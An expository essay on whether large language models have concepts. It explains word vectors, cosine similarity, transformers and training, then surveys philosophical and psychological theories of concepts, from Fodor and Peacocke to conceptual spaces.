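# Whether Large Language Models Have Concepts, and Whether Efficient Search Is Reasoning

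## Words, vectors and what a language model computes

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around such models. Inside the model, the text is represented only as long lists of numbers, and every step of the computation is arithmetic on those lists. Some people who study the models think the lists are concepts, or carry them, in roughly the sense in which a person has the concept of a dog or a debt. Others think the lists record only statistical associations, such as which expressions tend to occur together or in similar contexts.

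A second dispute is whether a language model that finds proofs or working programs by efficient search is thereby reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some systems generate many candidate answers and keep one that passes a test. Generating and testing candidates until one meets a goal is search. A satnav also searches efficiently when it looks for a short route, but few people would say that it reasons.

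### Words, categories, properties and concepts

The word "dog" is a string of three letters. It names a category whose members are all dogs, and those members share the property of being a dog. Different properties can define categories with the same members. For example, having a heart and having kidneys are different properties, even if every animal with one also has the other.

The concept of a dog, by contrast, is whatever lets a thinker tell dogs from other things, recall what she knows about dogs, and think about them. The same concept can occur in many thoughts, such as that dogs bark or that the neighbours ought to get a dog. Theories differ on what kind of thing a concept is.

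One word can express two concepts. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that lends money. Two words can also name the same substance but express different concepts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that swapping "H2O" for "water" leaves the truth of a sentence unchanged, though "H2O" would be out of place in a hiking guide. But a child can have a concept of water and none of hydrogen or oxygen, so she can think that a glass holds water without thinking that it holds H2O.

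These distinctions matter because a model trained on text deals directly only with words. If it produces "dog" in all the right places, that shows it can use the word, but not necessarily that it has the concept.

### Measuring the company a word keeps

The idea that word statistics can reveal meaning is older than language models. In the 1950s several linguists, including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. The range of contexts in which people use a word is its distribution, so this observation is called the distributional hypothesis. *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda 2026) gives the example of "cat" and "dog", which both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". Jurafsky and Martin use "ongchoi", a word few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, goes well over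 rice and has leaves that people serve with salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

To turn this into arithmetic, one counts. Suppose that in some small collection of texts "dog", "cat" and "car" occur near three other words this often (the numbers are invented):

| | near "fur" | near "vet" | near "engine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 6 | 1 |
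| cat | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A vector of three numbers represents an arrow in three-dimensional space. A longer vector represents an arrow in a space with more dimensions, which nobody can picture.

The dot product of two vectors is what one gets by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For dog and cat it is 8×9 + 6×5 + 1×0 = 102. For dog and car it is 8×0 + 6×1 + 1×9 = 15. The dot product is large when two words have high counts in the same columns, but it also grows with sheer frequency, since a common word has high counts everywhere. The remedy is to divide by the lengths of the two vectors. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so dog has length √(64 + 36 + 1), about 10.05, while cat comes to about 10.30 and car to about 9.06. The result of the division is the cosine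 of the angle between the arrows:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

For dog and cat this gives 102 / (10.05 × 10.30), or about 0.99, an angle of about 10 degrees. For dog and car it gives 15 / (10.05 × 9.06), or about 0.16, an angle of about 80 degrees. Doubling every count for "dog" would not change either cosine. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1, which is possible only with negative entries, that they point in opposite directions. Real counts show a similar pattern. Using Wikipedia counts for the neighbours "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 for "information" and "digital" and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry".

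The only information about dogs in this calculation came from what people wrote about them. The high cosine shows that the two words appear in similar contexts, which is a statistical association and a rather loose guide to meaning. Boleda describes the distributional hypothesis as a causal claim that meaning shapes use, but people who build word vectors infer meaning from use. Words can appear in similar contexts for reasons other than similar meaning, and the result depends on how many surrounding words are counted. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a window of two words on either side, the closest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools. With a window of five, they included "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", which belong to the same topic but don't name schools.

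Vectors of raw counts are very long and mostly zeros. Word2vec, a method from 2013, produces shorter vectors of perhaps a few hundred numbers by training a small classifier to judge whether one word is likely to occur near another. The vectors start out random. Each time "jam" occurs near "apricot" in the text, the procedure moves their vectors closer together and moves "apricot" away from randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". After training, the classifier is discarded and the vectors are kept. Jurafsky and Martin mention a mathematical result that word2vec implicitly optimises a function of a weighted table of counts, so a learned vector may still be only a summary of co-occurrence. Word2vec also gives each word a single vector, so the two senses of "bank" share one.

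### From tokens to activations

Language models begin with something like these word vectors and then change them to suit the context. Almost all of them use a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The pieces don't have to mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) shows that one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up an initial vector for each token, called its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs.

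The vectors next pass through a series of layers, each of which adjusts every vector. In one step, called attention, the model weights the earlier tokens by their relevance to each token and mixes in information from them in proportion. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may at first carry information about both animals and sport. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal information. Each layer has many attention "heads" that work in parallel and can specialise. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, mention that heads may track subject–verb agreement or link pronouns to the nouns they refer to, such as "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Another step in each layer transforms each vector separately.

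An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token position. The activation at "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings", so the model can represent the two senses separately, unlike methods that give each word a single vector. When researchers say they have found a concept inside a model, they usually mean a pattern in its activations, often a direction that correlates with some property of the text.

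The model converts the last layer's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure picks one of the more likely tokens and appends it to the text, and the model then repeats the computation for the next token.

### How training sets the weights

What the layers do to the vectors depends on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Training sets them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model receives text from the internet, books and other sources, often trillions of words of it, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token given those before:

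P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

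The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on sample requests with good replies. They also have people compare its outputs, and adjust the weights so that it produces more of the kind people prefer. In a newer kind of training, the model works on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or programs that must pass a test, and the procedure reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. The reward depends on the answer alone, so it does not show whether the model used inference, search or recall.

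This later training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore rejects the view that it only adds manners to an otherwise unchanged model. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations vary from one text to the next.

### A trained network is not a table of counts

Before neural networks became standard in the 2010s, the usual language model was an n-gram model, a table of how often each short sequence of words occurs in a body of text. It predicts the next word from the last few. The table treats words as unrelated strings. If the text contains "the dog chased" but never "the puppy chased", the table has no count for the second phrase, and the model must use cruder statistics to estimate how likely "chased" is after "the puppy". A neural network that has similar vectors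 for "dog" and "puppy" will give similar predictions after both, because what it learned about one carries over to the other.

A table cannot cover longer sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, so a corpus of ten trillion words could fill at most one in thirty billion of the table's entries. Language models handle inputs thousands of tokens long, and almost none of those inputs have occurred before.

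In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversation by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are Blockheads. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only so much, and researchers have shown that they also produce text absent from their training data.

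A more careful sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the network may be interpolating, meaning that it does well on cases close enough to its training examples and fails on the rest. The dog and the puppy fit this account, because similar inputs get similar outputs, and that doesn't obviously require a concept. The network is also a statistical model. Its improvement on a table shows that it generalises, but not how far or by what means.

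### What the training objective leaves open

One argument holds that language models have no concepts and do not reason because developers train them to predict the next token, and so predicting tokens is all they do. Keller and Eisenmann quote an argument of this type from the ethicist David Leslie, who describes models as stitching together strings according to how likely they are to occur together, and concludes that the models lack "the basic capacities for intersubjectivity, semantics and ontology".

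Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It leaves out later training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, which would be a mistake even if the model had never been fine-tuned. Knowing what a process selects for does not tell us what mechanisms it has produced. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction and has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

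Philosophers have also objected to the word "just" in "just a next-token predictor". In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why someone who wants a reductive description should stop at token prediction rather than say that the model merely multiplies numbers. Their answer is that developers optimised the model to predict tokens, and this history gives it that function. But later development can also change a thing's function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it as one. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but on this account it remains a water displacer because nobody redesigned it. Models that developers have refined to answer questions are like Play-Doh, in that they have acquired a new function. This is a good argument about what a model is for, but it doesn't establish how the model works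 inside, since a model could have the function of answering questions and carry it out by quite shallow means.

The training objective is also relevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) starts from the premise that the problem a system learned to solve helps explain what the system is like. It conjectures that next-word prediction shapes models more than instruction tuning does, because it takes up far more of their training. The paper predates the heavy use of training on checkable problems, but next-word prediction likely has some influence on what models are like.

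Avoiding the fallacy does not justify the opposite conclusion, that something sophisticated must be going on inside the model. To continue a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", a model could choose "are" by identifying "keys" as the subject. It could also use a simpler rule and match the verb to the nearest noun, which gives the wrong answer here, "is", but the right one in many English sentences. Pretraining rewards either method whenever it works. In this case the evidence favours the first method. Millière and Buckner report that modern models are sensitive to the structure of such sentences, and that erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's activations makes it worse at choosing the verb.

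Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, is a less tidy example. It predicts legal moves very well, and its activations encode the state of the board. Yet later studies suggest that it has no single consistent procedure for working out that state and relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right answer. Both models learned by predicting the next token. To find out how the models made their predictions, researchers had to test them on unfamiliar cases after training and examine their activations.

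## What it takes to have a concept

Testing a model on unfamiliar cases or examining its activations can show that it has the concept of a dog only if we know what having that concept requires. There is no agreement on what it requires. Laurence and Margolis (2012) note in *The Scope of the Conceptual* that theorists disagree about what concepts are, what they explain and even whether they exist.

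The philosopher Jerry Fodor lists three points about the concept of a dog in *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Christopher Peacocke's book *A Study of Concepts* (1992), and he expects Peacocke to accept them. The concept is what the word "dog" and its translations express, it is a part of thoughts about dogs, and all dogs, and only dogs, fall under it. The dispute is over what sort of thing fits this description and what a thinker must be able to do to have a concept.

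### Particulars, abilities and senses

On one view, concepts are mental representations, physical items in a thinker's head that stand for things in the world, much as printed words do. If someone thinks about birds on Monday and on Tuesday, two separate brain states occur, but they are of the same type, like two printings of the word "bird". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the default position in cognitive science. Its supporters argue that it explains how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts, since they could build them from a limited stock of reusable parts. They also argue that it explains how a physical process in the brain can be rational. A logician can write rules that operate only on the shapes of symbols and yet never lead from truths to a falsehood. If thoughts have parts with something like a shape, a brain could follow such rules too.

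Fodor's own version, informational atomism, holds that lawful relations between the mind and the world fix the whole content of a concept (Horsey 2006, *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*). Roughly, a mental symbol means dog because there is a law that dogs cause it to occur. The thinker's beliefs about dogs may help maintain this connection, for instance if she recognises dogs by their bark, but they are not part of what the symbol means. So, for Fodor, having the concept of a dog requires only being able to think about dogs or, as he prefers to put it, about the property of being a dog.

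Others hold that concepts are abilities. Fodor thinks this is the orthodox view, and that thinkers as different as Wittgenstein, Piaget, Dewey and Dennett would all agree that a concept is a capacity to recognise or to infer. In Ruth Millikan's version, having a concept of some kind of thing means being able to identify it again under different conditions, so that one can use what one has already learned about it. One attraction of such theories is that abilities show up in behaviour. Fodor calls the view a kind of pragmatism, because it usually makes having a concept a matter of knowing how to do something. He thinks it gets the order of explanation backwards. On his account, a person can recognise dogs partly because she has the concept of a dog, so having the concept cannot consist in recognising them.

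A third tradition comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses his classic example of the ancient Babylonian astronomers, who had one concept of Venus as the evening star and another of it as the morning star, without realising that both were the same planet. As with "water" and "H2O", the two concepts referred to the same thing, so they must have differed in how they presented it, which Frege called their sense. A sense is abstract, and many people can grasp the same one, just as they can grasp the same theorem.

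Peacocke builds on this. For him, two concepts are different if replacing one with the other can turn a thought that tells the thinker nothing into one that is news to her. "Now" and "6 o'clock" are different concepts even at six, since it can be news that it is now 6 o'clock. What makes a concept the one it is, he thinks, is its possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must do to count as grasping it. His best-known example is the concept that "and" expresses, conjunction. Conjunction is the concept C such that, to possess C, a thinker must find steps of these forms primitively compelling, and must do so because they have these forms:

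- from the two premises *p* and *q* to the conclusion *p* C *q*
- from *p* C *q* to *p*
- from *p* C *q* to *q*

A thinker finds a step primitively compelling if she accepts it immediately, without deriving it from anything else or needing anything else to support it. Someone who believes that it is raining and that it is cold, but has to consult a textbook before concluding that it is raining and cold, does not meet the condition. The condition uses the letter C so that the thoughts in the list do not already contain the concept it is meant to identify.

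The first step alone would not distinguish "and" from "or", because "*p* or *q*" also follows from *p* and *q*. The other two steps do, because "it is raining or cold" does not imply that it is raining. Peacocke holds that the steps also settle what the concept refers to, which is whatever function makes all three preserve truth. If *p* C *q* is true, the second and third steps require *p* and *q* to be true. If *p* and *q* are both true, the first requires *p* C *q* to be true. So *p* C *q* is true exactly when both parts are, which is the usual truth table for "and". Peacocke's later book *Truly Understood*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives truth and reference a larger role in explaining what it is to grasp a concept.

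A possession condition for "dog" is much harder to write. Fodor points out that people who have this concept can do many things that others can't, such as infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, but someone could have the concept without ever having heard of dog baths. The inference from "it is a dog" to "it is an animal" is a more promising candidate, but Hilary Putnam imagined people discovering that dogs are really robots from Mars. They would reject the inference while still thinking about dogs. Fodor guesses that, apart from trivial ones, there are no inferences that everyone with the concept has to accept.

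He also attacks the test of informativeness. His example is Jones, who was caught in an explosion because he didn't know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same thing. Learning this would have been informative to Jones, even though the two words express a single concept. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) also argues that the theory is circular and violates the requirement that different people be able to share a concept. These objections seem much stronger for "dog" than for "and", where the list of steps is short and almost everyone accepts it. Perhaps Peacocke's kind of possession conditions apply to logical concepts but not to most ordinary ones.

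### Definitions, prototypes, exemplars and theories

Psychologists have mostly asked instead what information people use to sort things into categories and draw conclusions about them. The oldest answer is a definition, a set of conditions that every member of the category meets and nothing else does. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man. But few everyday categories have definitions that anyone can state. Wittgenstein's example was games, some of which have no winner, some no opponent, and some no fixed rules.

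In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people use prototypes instead. A prototype is a set of properties that members of a category typically have, some of which count for more than others. Suppose that feathers are worth 4 points towards being a bird, flying 3, laying eggs 2 and singing 1, and that anything with at least 5 points counts as a bird. A robin gets 10. A penguin, which neither flies nor sings, gets 6 and just passes. A bat gets only the 3 points for flying and fails. A theory like this can explain why penguins seem to be birds but not very good examples of birds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that this effect is robust, and that people categorise atypical members more slowly and less accurately.

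A rival proposal is that people store a few actual examples, or exemplars, and compare new things with them. For instance, wooden spoons tend to be large and metal ones small. Remembering a spoon of each kind can preserve this link between material and size, which a plain list of typical properties loses.

On a fourth view, the knowledge behind a concept resembles a small theory, which includes beliefs about causes. In an experiment that Frank Keil reported in 1989, children heard about an animal that was born a skunk and came to look and behave like a cat. They reliably said that it was still a skunk, which neither similarity to a prototype nor similarity to examples explains. They seemed to assume that skunks share some hidden property that causes their appearance, so changing an animal's appearance does not change what kind of animal it is. Similarly, people know that flu goes with a virus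 and a runny nose, and also that the virus causes the runny nose.

Researchers have largely stopped arguing about which of these is correct, because people appear to use prototypes, exemplars and theories, sometimes for the same category on different occasions. The philosopher Edouard Machery concluded in 2009 that there are no concepts, since no single kind of thing does everything concepts were supposed to do. The encyclopedia favours the less drastic course of keeping the word "concept" for the representation that refers to, say, dogs, and calling the information that goes with it a conception. A dog breeder and a small child have very different conceptions of dogs, but both can think about dogs and disagree with each other about them.

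The distinction also separates how people sort things from what determines which things a concept refers to. A definition seemed to provide both, but a prototype can only help with sorting. A lifelike toy may resemble the prototype of a dog more closely than a hairless, three-legged dog does, but the toy is not a dog. So if a test shows that someone finds robins more typical than penguins, it reveals something about her conception of birds, but not what makes it a conception of birds.

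### Six candidate conditions

These theories suggest six conditions that a thinker might have to meet. Few theorists accept them all.

*Recognition across different presentations.* Someone who has the concept of a dog can usually tell when a dog is present, whether she sees it from behind, hears it through a wall or reads the word. Millikan treats this ability as essential, because a thinker who couldn't tell when she had met the same kind of thing again couldn't accumulate knowledge about it. Peacocke requires something similar for concepts such as red, which people apply directly to what they perceive. Fodor denies that recognition is necessary, remarking that a person could fail to notice the dog in even the most uncluttered landscape. Recognition is also not enough to establish which concept a person is using. If all and only the animals with hearts have kidneys, someone who sorts them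 correctly could be using either concept.

*The right inferences.* Drawing the right inferences is necessary for having a concept on Peacocke's theory, and on any other that identifies a concept by its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference, such as the theory of the American philosopher Robert Brandom. Developmental psychology gives this some support. The encyclopedia cites Susan Carey's work on how children come to understand division, where the key step is to see that repeatedly dividing a quantity makes it smaller but never reduces it to zero. A child who thinks that repeated halving soon leaves nothing may be able to share out sweets, but it is natural to say that she doesn't yet have the concept of division. The problem Fodor raised, of saying which inferences are essential and which merely reflect what people happen to believe, remains unsolved.

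*Reference.* A concept has to be about something other than the word for it. For Fodor, a concept's content is just what it refers to. Many philosophers who reject his atomism still agree that reference depends on facts outside the thinker, a position called externalism. In Putnam's thought experiment, two people are exactly alike on the inside, but one lives where the rivers and lakes contain H2O and the other where they contain a different liquid, XYZ. Each has a concept that refers to the liquid in her own surroundings. Theories differ on what connects a concept to the thing it refers to. One option is a reliable flow of information from the thing to the concept, and another is a history in which acting on the thing kept the pattern of behaviour in place. A later section considers whether either could connect a language model's internal states to the world. The condition must also be qualified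 for concepts such as unicorn, which purport to refer but have nothing to refer to.

*The possibility of error.* If a fox at dusk makes someone think "dog", she has made a mistake. Any theory on which concepts represent things must explain why it is a mistake, and why her concept doesn't refer to both dogs and foxes at dusk. This is especially hard for Fodor's theory, because foxes at dusk may cause the thought just as lawfully as dogs do. Brandom asks for a good deal more than a state that can be wrong. For him, someone who applies a concept takes on a commitment. She becomes responsible for drawing its consequences, finding reasons for it and giving up judgements that conflict with it, and others can hold her to this. As Wu (2026) points out in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, being able to misrepresent something does not imply being able to detect and correct every misrepresentation.

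The remaining two are *free combination* and *use independent of the present stimulus*. They concern what a thinker can do with a concept besides applying it to whatever is in front of her.

### Evans and Camp on combining thoughts

The standard statement of free combination is the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans formulated in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to Evans, a thinker who can think that *a* is F must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is G, for every property G she has a conception of. She must also be able to think that *b* is F, for every object *b* she can think about. So anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F.

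Evans arrived at this constraint by asking what the thought that John is happy has in common with the thought that Harry is happy, and with the thought that John is sad. He answered that they draw on shared abilities. Thinking that John is happy uses an ability to think about John and an ability to think of something as happy, and each can be used in other thoughts. If a creature could think that John is happy but not that Harry is, even though it could think about Harry in other ways, it would not really be using a concept of happiness. It would have a single undivided response to John's being happy. Under the constraint, a thinker with concepts of 20 people and 30 properties must be able to use those 50 abilities to think 20 × 30, or 600, thoughts.

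Evans added that the property must be of a suitable kind for the object, and philosophers disagree about whether a thinker has to be able to think, say, that Julius Caesar is a prime number. The constraint specifies which thoughts a thinker must be able to have, but leaves open how the thinker produces them. Fodor argued that the best explanation of this ability is an inner language whose symbols keep the same meaning in different thoughts. Evans preferred to speak only of abilities. One can therefore test whether a system combines concepts freely without first deciding whether it has such a language, and a later section describes attempts to do this with language models.

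Philosophers disagree about how much generality is required. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and offers a new argument for a weaker one. People may not fully meet the strong version. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Elisabeth Camp (2009) requires that a thinker be able to entertain many, but not necessarily all, of the possible combinations. She also sets a requirement for how the thinker comes to entertain them.

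Suppose an animal can represent a fruit as green and a bug as blue, and would represent a fruit as blue if it came across one. Camp calls this a causal-counterfactual way of meeting the constraint, because the new combination would occur if the right cause came along. The animal need not be able to produce the combination at any other time, or to do anything with it. For example, it might have learned that blue things make it ill, yet represent a fruit as blue and eat it anyway. It would then be failing to combine the two pieces of information, and its representations would be less general than they seemed.

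Camp therefore holds that conceptual thought also requires a thinker to form many of the combinations when the things they represent aren't in front of her. An animal that could represent the blue fruit it found yesterday, or a stick it would need to reach one, would be doing this, and it wouldn't need language. The requirement excludes many abilities that look conceptual from the outside. For example, English speakers hear a sharp difference between the first sounds of "rock" and "lock" and sort them effortlessly, but as the encyclopedia notes, someone can do this without any representation of the sound that she can use in deliberate thought.

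Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug-and-play devices*, suggests a reason why the use of concepts in reasoning has received less attention. Most experiments present people with a stimulus and record how they categorise it. But people also use concepts to work out what to do or what is the case when prompted only by a thought, as when someone lies awake planning a trip to Paris.

Quilty-Dunn does not accept Camp's condition. He thinks it is unclear what dependence on a stimulus amounts to, and he argues that concepts are representations of a certain sort, which in principle require no particular abilities. In his view, the representations that people use to perceive objects already have conceptual structure, which develops before a creature can use it in inference. If he is right, an infant might have concepts that it can't yet reason with. But his argument is about what concepts are, so Camp's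 condition can still be useful as a test for them. A creature that can use a representation when its object is absent gives better evidence of having a concept than one that only responds to what is in front of it.

### The parrot, the coin sorter, the patient and the elm

Brandom often introduces his theory with a question, which Wanderer quotes in *Parrots*: what is the difference between a person who reports that something is red and a parrot that reliably squawks "Raawk, that's red" in the same circumstances? Brandom answers that the person knows what follows from her report and what would count against it. If the thing is red, it is coloured and not green all over. If it is scarlet, that is a reason to call it red. The parrot's squawk has no such connections, so for Brandom it expresses no concept, however accurate the parrot is.

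Training the parrot to squawk "coloured" after "red" would not help much, because the bird would still not grasp that one supports the other. But Brandom stipulates that his parrot can do nothing except respond, and a real parrot that could answer separate questions about the colour, shape and material of a new object would be a harder case. Someone who accepted Camp's account could also deny that Brandom's parrot has the concept of red without making reasoning in language the test, on the grounds that it can't recombine its response or use it when nothing red is present.

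A coin-sorting machine is simpler still. It measures each coin's width, weight and magnetic properties and drops it into the right tube, whichever side is up and however dirty it is. It can go wrong, in a sense, by accepting a metal disc of the right size. But the people who use it set the standard of correctness. Daniel Dennett described a drinks machine built to take American quarters and then moved to Panama, where it accepted a local coin struck to the same specification. Accepting that coin would have been an error in the United States but was correct in Panama, though nothing inside the machine had changed. The machine also can't represent a quarter that isn't in the slot, or connect quarters with prices and debts.

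Tyler Burge's 1979 example supports the opposite view. A man knows that he has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years, that it is painful and that it is common in older people. He comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

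We would naturally say that the patient had a false belief about arthritis. But if having a concept required complete mastery of it, he never had the concept of arthritis. He had some other concept, perhaps of a disease that can affect both joints and thighs, and his belief might even have been true. The doctor would only have taught him a word, not corrected a mistake about his illness. Some philosophers do describe the case this way, but their description fits badly with the patient's own reaction, since he takes himself to have been wrong about his leg. It also has the odd result that nobody could be mistaken about anything essential to a concept, because each apparent mistake would show that the person had a different concept.

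Burge then imagines a man with the same physical history who lives in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including some in the thigh. That man's belief is true, and it is not about arthritis. The two men's beliefs differ only because the people around them use the word differently. Peacocke accommodates such cases by distinguishing the conditions for fully grasping a concept from the looser conditions for truly saying that someone has a thought involving it. A person can meet the looser conditions by partly understanding the concept and deferring to people who understand it better.

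In 1975 Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew that both were large trees that lose their leaves in autumn, but he knew nothing that distinguished them apart from their names. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he called a beech an elm, he was wrong. Something outside his head must therefore determine what the word refers to. Putnam proposed that speakers divide the labour, so that a few people can identify elms and the rest rely on them.

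This argument is strictly about what a word refers to, and one could reply that Putnam used the word "elm" correctly without having much of a concept. But he could wonder whether elms grow in Spain, hope that the council would plant some, and find out that he had been wrong about them, so he seems to have had thoughts about elms. There is presumably a limit to how little someone can know and still have such thoughts. Putnam himself held that a community expects a minimum of knowledge from its speakers, and that someone who didn't know that tigers have stripes would not count as having learned the word "tiger".

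| | Parrot, "red" | Coin sorter, quarters | Burge's patient, arthritis | Putnam, elms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Right inferences | no | no | most | a few |
| Free combination | no | no | yes | yes |
| Reference | disputed | disputed | yes | yes |
| Possibility of error | by the trainer's standard | by the owner's standard | yes | yes |
| Use without the stimulus | no | no | yes | yes |

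The parrot is far better at identifying red things than Putnam is at identifying elms, but Putnam has the stronger claim to a concept because he can combine his thoughts about elms with his other thoughts, have them when there are no trees around, and be corrected about them. So reliable response is too weak a test for having a concept, and complete mastery, whether in recognising things or in drawing inferences, is too strict. To leave it to experts to say which trees are elms, Putnam must also already have some idea of what a tree is and what an expert is, so a thinker could not acquire all her concepts by deferring to other people.

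### Degrees of possession, and machines

Four rows in the table allow for degrees. Putnam could learn to recognise elms in summer, then in winter, then from a piece of bark. A child may draw one consequence of division and miss another. If a concept is an ability, it seems to follow that people possess concepts to different degrees, as they speak French to different degrees. Fodor's theory leaves less room for this, because a thinker either can think about elms or can't. Learning more about elms develops her conception of them rather than her concept. The two views agree about most of the facts but differ where the ability is slight. An ability theorist can say that an infant or an animal has a little of a concept, while Fodor has to say whether it has the concept or not.

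For many purposes, asking which conditions a system meets, for which concept and how fully, is more informative than asking whether it has concepts. Wu recommends a similar approach to claims about what machines can do with the representations they have acquired, but takes no position on what it takes to have a concept. In one of Wu's examples, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so they answer every question about that map identically. But if both receive reports about another network of passages, only one can turn the reports into a new map. The six conditions don't include the ability to learn new concepts, and successfully applying an old concept doesn't show that a system can learn a new one.

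A theory designed for human beings might also exclude machines unfairly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes concepts as elements of deliberate conscious thoughts that consist of physical particulars in the brain and perhaps the body. Taken literally, this would exclude any computer before anyone had examined it. The mention of the brain seems incidental, since the arguments for mental representations concern recombination and rational processing, which a computer might in principle do. The mention of consciousness is harder to dismiss. None of the six conditions mentions consciousness, so someone who thinks that only conscious beings have concepts needs a separate argument. The encyclopedia also allows that concepts may turn out to occur in processing that isn't conscious.

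The answer also depends partly on whether one starts with what concept users share with other creatures or with what sets them apart, a choice Brandom describes. Someone who starts with the similarities may see the parrot and even the coin sorter as primitive cases, and will find it easy to credit a language model with some grasp of concepts. Brandom starts with the differences, and takes concepts to belong to creatures that can make claims and give reasons for them. This excludes most animals, but it may not exclude chatbots so easily, since they at least appear to give reasons.

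Human standards can also be too lenient for a machine. When a person says that elms are deciduous trees and asks whether they grow in Spain, listeners assume that she can combine the concept with others, think about elms when none are present and accept correction, because people who talk like that nearly always can. The same sentences are weaker evidence when they come from a system that learned from trillions of words produced by people, since it might meet all six conditions or very few. Each condition therefore needs its own test.

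## Concepts as positions in a space of similarities

One theory of concepts seems to fit language models well, although psychologists and philosophers developed it long before they existed. It holds that concepts are positions or regions in a space, that similar concepts lie close together, and that what a thinker can do with a concept depends on where it lies in relation to others. If this is true of people, a system that computes with vectors at least has the right kind of parts for having concepts.

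### Maps of similarity

The psychologist Roger Shepard pioneered the use of multidimensional scaling, which turns judgments of similarity into a map. People rate how alike the items in each pair are, and a procedure places the items as points so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. Suppose the ratings for red, yellow, green and blue put each colour 10 units from two of the others and 14 from the third. No arrangement on a line fits these distances, but a square with sides of 10 does, since its diagonals are about 14.1. When Shepard applied the method to Gösta Ekman's data on how people rated real colours, the points formed a circle. Violet and red were near each other although they lie at opposite ends of the spectrum, so the map shows how colours look to people rather than how their wavelengths differ.

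The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors turned such maps into a theory of concepts in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). Each dimension in his spaces has its own meaning, such as hue or brightness. He proposed that a natural property is a convex region, one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If two shades are both red, every shade between them is red too. "Red or green" is not a natural property by this definition, because the line from red to green passes through colours that are neither. A concept such as apple combines regions from several spaces, including those for colour, shape and taste.

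Convex regions fit well with prototypes. If a thinker assigns each thing to the category with the nearest prototype, the boundary between two categories consists of the points equally far from both prototypes. These points form a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. Each category contains the points on its prototype's side of all its boundaries, and a region defined this way is always convex.

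The philosopher Paul Churchland applied the idea to the brain. The activity levels of all its neurons at a given moment define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In his theory, called state-space semantics, the brain represents things by such points, and a representation's content depends on its position in the space.

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, extend the account to concepts of every kind. They propose that "accordion", "seven" and "things to take from a burning house" are all points in a space of perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. A person stores one vector for each lasting concept and transforms it differently for different tasks, such as judging similarity, listing features or producing a definition. On this proposal, psychologists who found evidence for prototypes, definitions and small theories were studying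 different uses of the same vectors. A vector gets its meaning only from its relations to other vectors and its conceptual role in a larger computation.

### Typicality and analogy

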